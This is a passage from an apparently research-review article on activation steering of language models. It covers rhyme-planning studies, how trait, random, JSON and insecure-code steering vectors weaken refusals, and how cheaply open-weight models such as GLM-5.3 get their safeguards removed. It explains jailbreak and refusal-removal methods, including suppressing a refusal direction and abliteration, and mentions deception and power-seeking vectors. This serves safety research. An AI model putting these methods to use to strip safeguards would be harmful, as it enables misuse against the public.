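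*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* compares levels of detail within the same kind of behaviour, which removes some of this mixture. In one example, the most general target is enthusiasm, the next is celebratory emphasis, and the most specific is the word "hooray". Each answer received a combined score from 0 to 4 for showing the target, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The scores for the sentiment targets in Gemma 2 9B were:

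| Method | General intent | Manner of expression | Particular word or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Difference of averages | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Prompting | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |

Difference-of-averages steering worked nearly as well as prompting for general enthusiasm, but almost never produced the specified word. Writing "hooray" somewhere in an answer requires little planning, so this is strong evidence that a rule can resist steering for reasons other than planning. A likely reason is that the word takes up very little of the text. The example answers with and without the target differ as little as possible, and the word may contribute only a small part of the average difference between them.

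How researchers make the vector matters a good deal. The trained vector, optimised on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 1.64 on the same task. Stolfo and colleagues also got models to include specified words more often, using vectors made from instructions to include them. Steering can therefore make a model include a specified word, although the usual method rarely does.

### Rhyme as a test of planning

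Rhyme tests the planning explanation more directly, because a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word of a line will often find that no rhyming word fits. If planning made a behaviour hard to steer, rhyme should be among the hardest to steer.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and tried to change the rhyme of the second, using ten groups of rhyming words. To make a vector, they compared the model's average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and lines with another, such as "pain". They added the vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and the model then wrote the second line without further interference.

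This worked in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one, and only two of the models that were weakest at rhyming fell well short. In one example, the first line ended in "wing", and the unsteered model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

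Maar and colleagues measured this preparation by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete what was left. Although the model no longer had a rhyme to match, it chose a word with the steered rhyme about as often as it recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines. The words in the middle of the line had therefore made the intended ending more likely. In a separate test with questions, steering towards an answer such as "whale" instead of "elephant" also made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

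The researchers traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but affected the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. In four worked examples, setting only these two heads' activations to their values under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. This shows how one addition to a model's activations can have an effect that depends on position, since the vector changed the rhyme and the model's existing mechanisms applied it at the right time.

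### Planning ahead or looking back

It is less clear that all these models planned in the usual sense. One poet might choose a rhyme before starting the second line and keep it in mind, while another might look back at the first line while writing. Steering the last word of the first line would affect both poets, because it changes what they see when they look back.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) designed a stricter test to separate these possibilities. They looked for a plan at the line break, which comes after the rhyming word and before the second line. First, they trained classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the model's activations there. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and in Gemma 3 models of every size, the activations contained more information about the rhyme at the line break than just after it. But this doesn't show that the models use that information.

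To test which token's activations determined the rhyme, Ma and Rui ran each model on two first lines that differed only in the rhyming word, such as "doom" and "dread". They then copied the activations at one token from the second run into the first. Copying at the rhyming word often made most models with at least 3 or 4 billion parameters switch rhymes. Copying at the line break clearly did so only in Gemma 3 27B, where up to 63 per cent of second lines took the new rhyme. The other 13 models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the rhyming word.

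The 63 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent. But the contrast between models is convincing. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors on the largest model of each family, using far more data. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 27B and had essentially no effect in the other two models. In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyming word to the line break about halfway through the layers, mostly through five attention heads.

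The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. The studies differ mainly in how they define planning. Maar and colleagues count it as planning when a change at the end of the first line alters both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui also require the model to rely on information stored at a separate point after the rhyming word. A model that keeps attending to the rhyming word itself could therefore meet only the first definition.

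Under either definition, the result weakens the claim that planning makes a behaviour resist steering. If the models plan, their plans can be easy to steer. If most of them only look back, they can satisfy a constraint on a later word without a separate plan, so there is less reason to think the vowel rule needs one.

Steering had an easier task in both experiments, however, because the text before the second line already established that the model was writing a couplet. The vector only had to change which rhyme the model used, not whether or where it rhymed. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the model choose "night" over "light", or the reverse, steering changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They describe this as a smaller effect than steering towards a whole group of rhymes. Enthusiasm was likewise an easier target than the word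 "hooray".

### Tendencies and rules

A better dividing line is whether the same tendency is appropriate throughout an answer or the right behaviour depends on position, a count or the particular request. The main cases compare as follows:

| Target | Needs planning? | Is the same push right at every word? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-lowercase text | No | Yes | Worked well for Stolfo and colleagues |
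| All capital letters | No | Yes | Worked well for Stolfo and colleagues, but often scored below the prompt for Bas and Novak |
| A closing sentence that varies by request | Little | No | Failed unless the sentence was in the prompt |
| One particular word, such as "hooray" | Little | No | Failed with a difference of averages, partly worked with a trained vector |
| A different rhyme in a couplet | Yes, or looking back | No, but the vector acts at only one token | Worked in 23 models |
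| A vowel at the start of each sentence | Hardly any | No | No published score |

This distinction explains the cases better than planning does, but it has exceptions. Capital letters should be easy to steer under it, yet steering for them failed in one study, which suggests that the layer or the recipe can matter as much as the target. Quotation marks should be difficult, but steering often helped with them. The distinction also concerns what the vector has to supply. If the prompt or the model's training already provides the rule, a vector can strengthen it or change one of its details. A vector usually does much worse when it has to supply both the rule and when to apply it.

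The same distinction applies to misaligned behaviour. A constant steering vector suits exaggeration, flattery and unfounded claims, which fit almost any sentence. Concealing a particular fact is more like writing a closing sentence that varies by request, because it depends on which fact to hide and when that fact becomes relevant. In Luikham's experiment, where steering made a model contradict what it had just read, the prompt supplied the fact and the vector supplied the tendency to deceive. A power-seeking agent that behaved well until it had a chance to gain access would likewise need a condition as well as a tendency. Scores for how deceptive or power-hungry a model sounds can't show whether a constant vector would produce this more selective behaviour.

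## Does steering toward one trait weaken the rest of a model's safety training?

Bas and Novak inferred from their trait scores that steering can bypass a model's safety training, but they didn't measure whether the steered model still refused harmful requests. Researchers who have measured refusals find that steering often weakens them, and that the size of the effect depends little on how dangerous the trait sounds. Steering with a vector meant for a harmless purpose, or even a random vector, can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, while steering towards coordination with other AIs can make it refuse more.

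Adding a deception vector to a model could have three effects, any of which can occur without the others. The model might lie about a mistake it would otherwise have admitted, which means the trait has become stronger. It might write a phishing email on request, which means its refusals have failed. Or it might tell a bored user who hadn't asked for anything harmful to try something dangerous, which means it has become harmful on a subject unrelated to the vector. Researchers call all three "misaligned", which makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

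### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a chat model's activations largely determined whether it refused. The direction separates activations on harmful instructions from those on harmless ones. Suppressing it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This suggested that safety training had left refusal dependent on a small part of the model's internal state, which anyone with access to the activations could change.

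Later studies found several directions that influence refusal independently of one another, so "the refusal direction" is better understood as the most influential direction that one method finds, rather than the model's only mechanism for refusing. It is still useful for testing whether a vector made for another purpose interferes with refusal.

Suppose a model has two activations, and the refusal direction is (0, 1), so a higher second number makes refusal more likely. A boastfulness vector of (3, −1) would make the model more boastful and also less likely to refuse. A vector of (3, 1) would make it equally boastful but more likely to refuse. The cosine similarity between the first vector and the refusal direction is −1/√10, or about −0.32, and for the second it is 0.32. To stop a vector v from acting along a refusal direction r of length 1, a researcher can subtract the part that overlaps:

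v′ = v − (v · r)r

For the first vector this gives (3, −1) − (0, −1) = (3, 0), which affects only boastfulness.

### Nine traits in six models

Li and colleagues made vectors for nine traits and added them to six chat models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, both plainly and inside two simple jailbreak prompts (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Most of the large changes occurred with a jailbreak prompt. The rate usually moved by less than 15 points on plain requests, but often rose by more than 30 with the jailbreak prompts. The paper's opening example, in which a self-awareness vector alone raises the rate in Qwen2.5 14B from 4 to 42 per cent, is far from typical.

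Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more willing to answer harmful requests, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. Steering towards self-awareness did the same, which is harder to explain. Steering towards coordination with other AIs lowered the attack success rate, even though it sounds like a trait that safety researchers should worry about. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also lowered it, but made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests too. Subtracting a vector instead of adding it roughly reversed its effect.

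Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these differences much better than the meaning of the trait did. Vectors pointing away from refusal raised the attack success rate, and those pointing towards it lowered it. The table gives the share of the variation between traits that overlap explains (R²), then how much steering's effect on the attack success rate shrank, on average, when the researchers removed the overlapping part.

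| Model | Plain requests | First jailbreak prompt | Second jailbreak prompt | Reduction after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19% |

With the first jailbreak prompt, overlap explains at least 85 per cent of the variation in every model except the smallest. Each figure comes from only nine vectors, so the true value behind an R² of 0.87 could be as low as about 0.5. But the relationship is strong in nearly every row and column, which would be unlikely by chance.

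Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. With the first jailbreak prompt, each drop of 0.1 in cosine similarity went with a rise of about 13 points per unit of steering strength in Qwen2.5 7B and 19 points in the 32B model. But on plain requests, the same drop went with a rise of only two or three points in all four Qwen models, with no clear trend by size. The difference between larger and smaller models therefore seems to come from how steering combines with a jailbreak prompt. Also, a unit of steering strength may not be an equally large push in every model.

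As the last column shows, removing the overlap with the refusal direction removed at most a quarter of the effect, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the overlap causes most of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of the vector may overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may rebuild the removed part. Another possibility is that making a model more agreeable changes many things at once, including its position along the refusal direction, and that this one change doesn't cause most of the extra compliance.

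### What happened with hallucination

Li and colleagues included hallucination among their nine traits, but in their text they don't report a figure for it or list it among the traits that clearly raised or lowered the attack success rate. Overlap with the refusal direction explains most of the variation between traits, so the hallucination vector's effect on refusals probably also depended mostly on how far it pointed towards or away from that direction.

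Even a large rise would have been hard to interpret. Under the judge model's instructions, an otherwise harmless answer counts as jailbroken if it includes disinformation or misleading information. A hallucinating model might respond to a request for a dangerous recipe with useless, invented nonsense, and the judge could still record a successful attack. To measure failed refusals, the judge would have to ignore whether the answer was true and score only whether the model had tried to help.

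In Siu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one kind of hallucination partly jailbroke the model. This suggests that hallucination and refusal are connected, but the tests did not show what increasing hallucination would do.

### More power-seeking, but no less willing to refuse

The evidence on power-seeking is better. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied steering vectors for power-seeking, corrigibility and self-awareness in two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose these traits because they were the most steerable. This gives some support to Bas and Novak's claim about power-seeking, although corrigibility, nearly its opposite, was also chosen. They tested each steered model on plain harmful requests and on six kinds of jailbreak.

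In Qwen2.5 7B, the power-seeking vector raised a judge's rating of the trait by 1.10 on a 10-point scale. It also weakened the model's refusals, raising the attack success rate by an average of 8.9 percentage points across the seven kinds of test, though neither effect was very large.

Li and Kasneci then tested whether the two effects could be separated. For each vector, they used an optimisation program to search for a direction to remove. The aim was to make the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the original model, while preserving the vector's effect on the trait and not causing more refusals of harmless requests. After they removed the direction it found, the power-seeking vector raised the trait by 1.11 points, almost exactly as much as before, but the attack success rate was now 6.8 points below the unsteered model's.

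The results were similar across the three traits. These are average attack success rates over all the traits and tests:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vectors without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vectors without the direction the program found | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

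Removing the usual refusal direction helped noticeably only in Qwen2.5 14B. Removing the directions the program found worked far better. These directions varied from trait to trait, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84, and the one for power-seeking tended to be the most distinct. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the average of the three directions from a sycophancy vector reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Different vectors therefore seem to weaken refusal through related but not identical mechanisms.

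The program may sometimes have compensated for the damage instead of finding the part of each vector that caused it, because it could improve its score by making the model refuse more than it had originally. In one test on Llama, the researchers dropped the requirements to preserve the trait and to avoid unnecessary refusals. The attack success rate fell slightly below the unsteered model's, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the trait score fell by 4.15. Li and Kasneci describe the damaging part of a vector as separable but "tightly entangled" with the parts that affect the trait and appropriate refusals.

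The experiment shows that a model can become more power-seeking without becoming easier to jailbreak. An increase in power-seeking alone is therefore not enough evidence that safety training as a whole has failed.

### Random vectors

If steering toward a trait weakens refusals, the trait itself may not be the cause, because any large enough disturbance might have the same effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with random vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Their models refused every harmful request without steering, but gave harmful answers 1 to 13 per cent of the time with random steering, depending on the model and the request. The paper's first version, from September 2025, gave a range of 2 to 27 per cent. The revised range leaves out one extreme result, in which the strongest steering made Llama 3.1 8B comply with one request 18 per cent of the time.

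The most informative test used 1,000 random vectors and 100 harmful requests, at steering strengths that had little effect on general knowledge scores. On average, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8 per cent. The judge model counted incoherent answers as safe, so these figures exclude nonsense about dangerous subjects. People checked 100 of the answers it had marked as harmful and agreed on 94.

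The researchers also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of them unrelated to harm. The overall rate of harmful answers was again 4.6 per cent. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model answer at least one harmful request. Features labelled as "brand identity" or as modal verbs such as "might" were among the most effective. Korznikov and colleagues tried the brand identity feature through a public steering service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. When they asked for a scam email, the model's reply began with a refusal but then included the email.

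But even the most effective feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked on one category of harm was seldom much better than average on another. With random steering, Llama complied with 13 per cent of requests involving fraud and deception, but only 0.1 per cent of those involving sexual content or economic harm. Random steering made the model's safety training fail occasionally, on requests that would have been hard to predict, rather than removing it.

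The 30 features that caused the most harmful answers overlapped with the refusal direction hardly more than chance would predict. Their average cosine similarity with it was 0.027. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that overlap predicts the damage very well. A likely explanation is that a vector can weaken refusals in two ways. If it points away from refusal, it pushes the model towards compliance on nearly every request, and the effect can be large. A vector pointing in some unrelated direction disturbs the model's processing and occasionally makes it answer a request it was already close to answering, which would produce small, patchy effects like the ones Korznikov and colleagues observed.

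A deliberate attack can raise harmful compliance much more. Korznikov and colleagues designed steering vectors to work on requests the vectors had never been tested on. In Falcon3 7B, harmful compliance rose from 5.7 per cent under random steering to 63.4 per cent. The average increase across models was about fourfold, although the method had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5 32B. Because these vectors were designed to cause harmful compliance, the results don't measure how refusals change when someone only wants to amplify a trait.

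The random vectors also make the earlier results harder to judge, because Li and colleagues didn't compare their trait vectors with random ones of the same strength. A rise of four or five points on plain requests might therefore have come from disturbing the model, though a rise or fall of 50 points almost certainly didn't.

### Vectors made for harmless purposes

A company that steers its own model to make it more useful might weaken its refusals by accident. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two vectors that a developer might use, one to stop a model refusing harmless requests and one to make it answer in JSON. Each was tested in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B on 400 harmful requests.

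The compliance and JSON vectors both did what the developer wanted. In Llama 2, for example, the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61 to 74 per cent. But both vectors also increased harmful answers in all three models, even without a jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate in Llama 3 from 2 to 38.5 per cent, and the JSON vector raised it in Llama 2 from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

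The compliance result isn't very surprising. The researchers found a direction that separated refusing from complying, then reversed it to make the vector. Their examples were all harmless, but a vector that discourages refusal in general should also discourage appropriate refusals. The JSON vector is a better test because it has no obvious connection to safety.

Both vectors also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded on 77 per cent of requests to unsteered Llama 2, about 89 per cent with the JSON vector and 95 per cent with the compliance vector. The JSON vector raised the success rates of two other attacks by less, from 10 to 14 per cent and from 20 to 26 per cent. Those tests used only 50 requests, so the increases amount to two and three extra answers.

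Xiong and colleagues think the first few words explain much of the effect. A chat model usually begins a refusal with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and then tends to continue refusing. A model steered towards JSON is more likely to start with a bracket, and a refusal follows less naturally from that. When the researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions for each token, the biggest differences were in the first few tokens, and the gap quickly levelled off after that.

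They also found that steering moved the model's representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot, 58 per cent of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side with the JSON vector, and 61 per cent with the compliance vector. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances badly, so this is weaker evidence than the change in the opening words. The percentages are also nearly equal, although the compliance vector did far more damage.

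If the opening words matter this much, they may help explain why a trait's meaning predicts so little about the attack success rate. A vector for flattery, a file format or a bold tone can raise that rate just by making the usual opening of a refusal less likely.

Testing only plain requests could miss much of the damage. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore ask separately whether steering preserves the model's general abilities, whether it preserves related behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and whether that behaviour survives adversarial prompts. They study steering against unnecessary refusals and against hallucination. Li and Kasneci cite this paper, along with work by Korznikov and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, as evidence that steering can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

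### Harm across unrelated subjects

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on examples of insecure code could make it express harmful views on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on one narrow task. It differs from a failure to refuse, because the model may still refuse a direct request for something dangerous but give a disturbing answer to an innocent question.

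Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering could have a similar effect. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and made vectors from the average change this caused in each model's activations. They added these vectors to the original models and tested them on StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests. An answer counted only if a judge model rated it harmful and reasonably coherent.

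| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
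| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

The original models gave almost no harmful answers, while the steered models answered between 11 and 62 per cent of requests harmfully. Every steered model gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned model that supplied its vector. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less stray code, which would make them more useful to someone who wanted them.

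A vector can be more harmful than the training it came from, even in Llama, where fine-tuning slightly reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT. This is probably because steering exaggerates the change from fine-tuning. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, adding the average change once produced harmful answers to 0.32 per cent of requests, compared with about 20 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Adding a larger multiple raised the share to 37 per cent. A still larger multiple brought it down to zero, but only because the model had stopped making sense, with just 4 of its 313 answers coherent enough to count.

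Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports also increased harmful answers, so the effect wasn't limited to code. In a control, vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code didn't produce a comparable increase. This suggests that what the models learned mattered, not just the fact that they were fine-tuned.

Both tests in the experiment consist of harmful requests, so a high score means that the model complied when it should have refused. The requests covered 16 categories, from malware to political campaigning, and the failures were broad. But Betley and colleagues' finding was striking because their models volunteered harmful ideas in response to ordinary questions, which these tests don't include. Cao and colleagues' main results are therefore strong evidence that a vector can make a model comply with harmful requests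 on many subjects, but much weaker evidence that it can make a model generally malicious.

These vectors are also weak evidence of how easily someone could unalign a model, because making them required first fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Anyone who has done that already has a model that gives more harmful answers in most cases. The vector adds to that effect but doesn't remove the need for fine-tuning.

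In *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) used optimisation to find a steering vector from a single example instead of averaging over many. As Cao and colleagues describe it, vectors that steered a model towards writing vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. This is closer to emergent misalignment in the original sense, because the questions didn't ask for anything harmful. It also suggests that a model can become broadly harmful without fine-tuning, although optimising a vector takes more work than subtracting two averages.

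Korznikov and colleagues' features, by contrast, seldom carried over from one kind of harm to another. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the vectors came from different sources. A random vector or a brand identity feature isn't directed at anything harmful, so it causes scattered failures, whereas a vector made from examples of harmful behaviour can capture something those examples share with other kinds of harm. The deception and power-seeking vectors in the fifty-behaviour study also came from examples of bad behaviour, so their effects might spread in the same way. But Bas and Novak scored each vector only for the trait it was made for.

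### What amplifying a trait does to refusals

The average effect of Li and Kasneci's three trait vectors on plain requests was much smaller than their effect on jailbreaks. At the strength used for their main results, the attack success rate rose by 0.6 points in Qwen2.5 7B, 1.4 in Qwen2.5 14B and 8.0 in Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing the Llama result with the effects of other vectors on small Llama models shows how modest it is:

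| Type of vector | Model | Change in harmful answers to plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Llama 3.1 8B | +4.6 points |
| Power-seeking, corrigibility and self-awareness, on average | Llama 3.1 8B | +8.0 points |
| JSON format | Llama 2 7B | +11.5 points |
| Made from insecure-code fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | +18 points on StrongREJECT, +30 on HEx-PHI |
| Compliance | Llama 3 8B | +36.5 points |

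The studies used different requests, judges and steering strengths, so small differences between rows mean little. But the trait vectors' effects are much closer to those of the random vectors than to that of the compliance vector, and a formatting vector did at least as much damage as the trait vectors. Part of the trait vectors' effect on Llama may therefore come from disturbing the model in general, rather than from the traits themselves. Subtracting the trait vectors also made Llama more vulnerable to several jailbreaks, which would be surprising if the traits were responsible.

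Llama did worse under stronger steering. At the highest strength Li and Kasneci tested, the average rise on plain requests was 24.4 points, compared with 2.0 and 5.2 in the two Qwen models. Bas and Novak also used Llama 3.1 8B, and steered it hard enough to cut its coherence to about half the maximum. Some of its refusals probably did fail, so Bas and Novak may have been right that steering weakened its safety training. But a vector for something unrelated to safety, such as double spacing, might have weakened it by a similar amount.

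It is unclear whether steering toward deception would weaken or strengthen refusals, because none of these studies reports an attack success rate for a deception vector. Such a vector might weaken refusals if it pointed away from the refusal direction, as the sycophancy vector does, or strengthen them if it pointed toward it, as the vector for coordination with other AIs does. The steered model could answer harmful requests more readily if it had learned to associate deception with villains, or answer fewer of them if it became evasive.

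## What does cheap steering add to the misuse of open-weight models?

Steering adds little for someone who wants dangerous help from an open-weight model, even though making a steering vector takes very few resources, as Bas and Novak suggest. That is because the person can already download a copy whose refusals somebody else has removed, and this copy will usually comply more often and lose less quality than a heavily steered model. Steering is more useful to someone who wants a model to mislead the people who rely on it, though a written instruction or some fine-tuning will often do that too.

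### The cost of a vector

Bas and Novak made each vector from 200 examples. Suppose each example is about 300 tokens long. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so for an 8-billion-parameter model the total is:

200 × 300 × 2 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ operations

A data-centre graphics processor can sustain a few hundred trillion operations a second, so this takes about three seconds. Figures in Vonk (2026), *Open weights, no brakes*, imply a rental price of $2 an hour, so three seconds costs less than a fifth of a cent. If the model has to write the example answers first, the job takes minutes, because a model writes one token at a time.

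The finished vector has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or about 8 kilobytes in total, while the model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes. Applying the vector takes 4,096 additions per token, on top of the 16 billion operations the model already performs, so steering hardly slows the model down.

### Tuning, testing and spoiled answers

Testing whether a vector works costs far more than making it. Suppose someone tries 20 strengths at each of 5 layers, with 100 questions per combination. The model then generates 10,000 answers, or three million tokens, fifty times as many as the vector required. A judge model has to rate each answer twice, once for the trait and once for coherence. If each rating involves reading 600 tokens, at $2 per million tokens, the judging costs $24, which is still cheap but more than ten thousand times the cost of the vector.

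The tuning doesn't necessarily carry over to another model. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that Gemma 2 9B needed a range of strengths roughly ten times as wide as three other models of similar size needed. They also found that steering towards longer reasoning lengthened it gradually until the models ran on without stopping and then collapsed. Steering towards shorter reasoning cut its length by 12 to 30 per cent, depending on the model, before the models suddenly failed.

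A quick check can miss this kind of damage. Bhandari and Wade applied their vector only at the last token, so it acted just once on each multiple-choice question, and the model's score on a knowledge test stayed flat however strong the vector was. When they applied the vector at every token, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent. Steering also made the answers in the fifty-behaviour study much less coherent, so an attacker would have to sort usable answers from unusable ones, which could easily cost more than the computing.

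Steering works on cheap hardware. Bhandari and Wade mainly asked whether it still works after compression, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller machine. Steering vectors made from compressed models pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.945. When steering had equal effects on sentiment, the resulting loss of mathematical accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between 8-bit models and the originals. The results for 4-bit compression were less certain, and in one model it cut mathematical accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent even without steering. A laptop user might therefore lose more quality to compression than to moderate steering.

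### What an attacker can do without steering

The easiest alternative to steering is a prompt. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. In their simulations, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. According to Vonk, the least effective technique was a cover story about the purpose of the request, which is free and takes no skill.

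Fine-tuning takes more computing than making a vector, but the difference hardly matters on a small model. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as reading, so one pass through 1,000 examples of 300 tokens takes about 15 times as much as making the vector. That is still less than a minute at full speed. Steering could save much more on a large model, because training needs far more memory than running the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and they fill 640 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with the hardware to run the model could steer it, but that hardware might not be enough to fine-tune it.

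An attacker can also edit the parameters to remove refusals. Vonk reports that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing and estimated that an experienced team would need about a quarter as much. The edited model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 per cent, and did no worse on science questions.

Anthropic's figure of a few thousand dollars and the estimate of a fifth of a cent measure different things. GLM-5.3 is forty times the size of the model in the estimate, and Anthropic's figure presumably covers repeated attempts and testing. Anthropic's figure is probably a better guide to the cost of a finished, reliable modification of a leading model, whether an edit or a vector. Only one person has to pay for an edited model, since everyone else can download it.

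### Copies with the refusals removed

Researchers and journalists have counted altered models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

| Source | Period | Count | What it covers |
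|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | 11,598 | Models identified as uncensored |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found through safety-related keywords |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | Repositories linked to removing safeguards, including copies |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as having their safeguards removed |

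The definitions differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Of the 12,360 repositories that Garcia and colleagues found, only 3,471 were original altered models, while 8,164 were compressed copies and the rest were merged models and harmful datasets. A language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked the results against human judgement, so the totals are approximate.

People download these models in large numbers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the ten most popular each had at least 2.6 million, so a typical model probably had far fewer than the average. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what does abliteration actually cost*, describes an altered model with 27 billion parameters that had been downloaded about 216,000 times. Download counts overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the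 same file many times.

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and found that they work as their makers intend, complying with an average of 80.0 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. That rise of about 61 percentage points is much larger than the average rise of 8 points in harmful compliance that Li and Kasneci's trait vectors produced in Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

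Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily designed for either purpose. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, usually under other people's accounts, so taking down the original leaves most copies available.

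Some users don't need to run a model themselves. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that a start-up had begun offering a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for security testing and similar work. The company says the model still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

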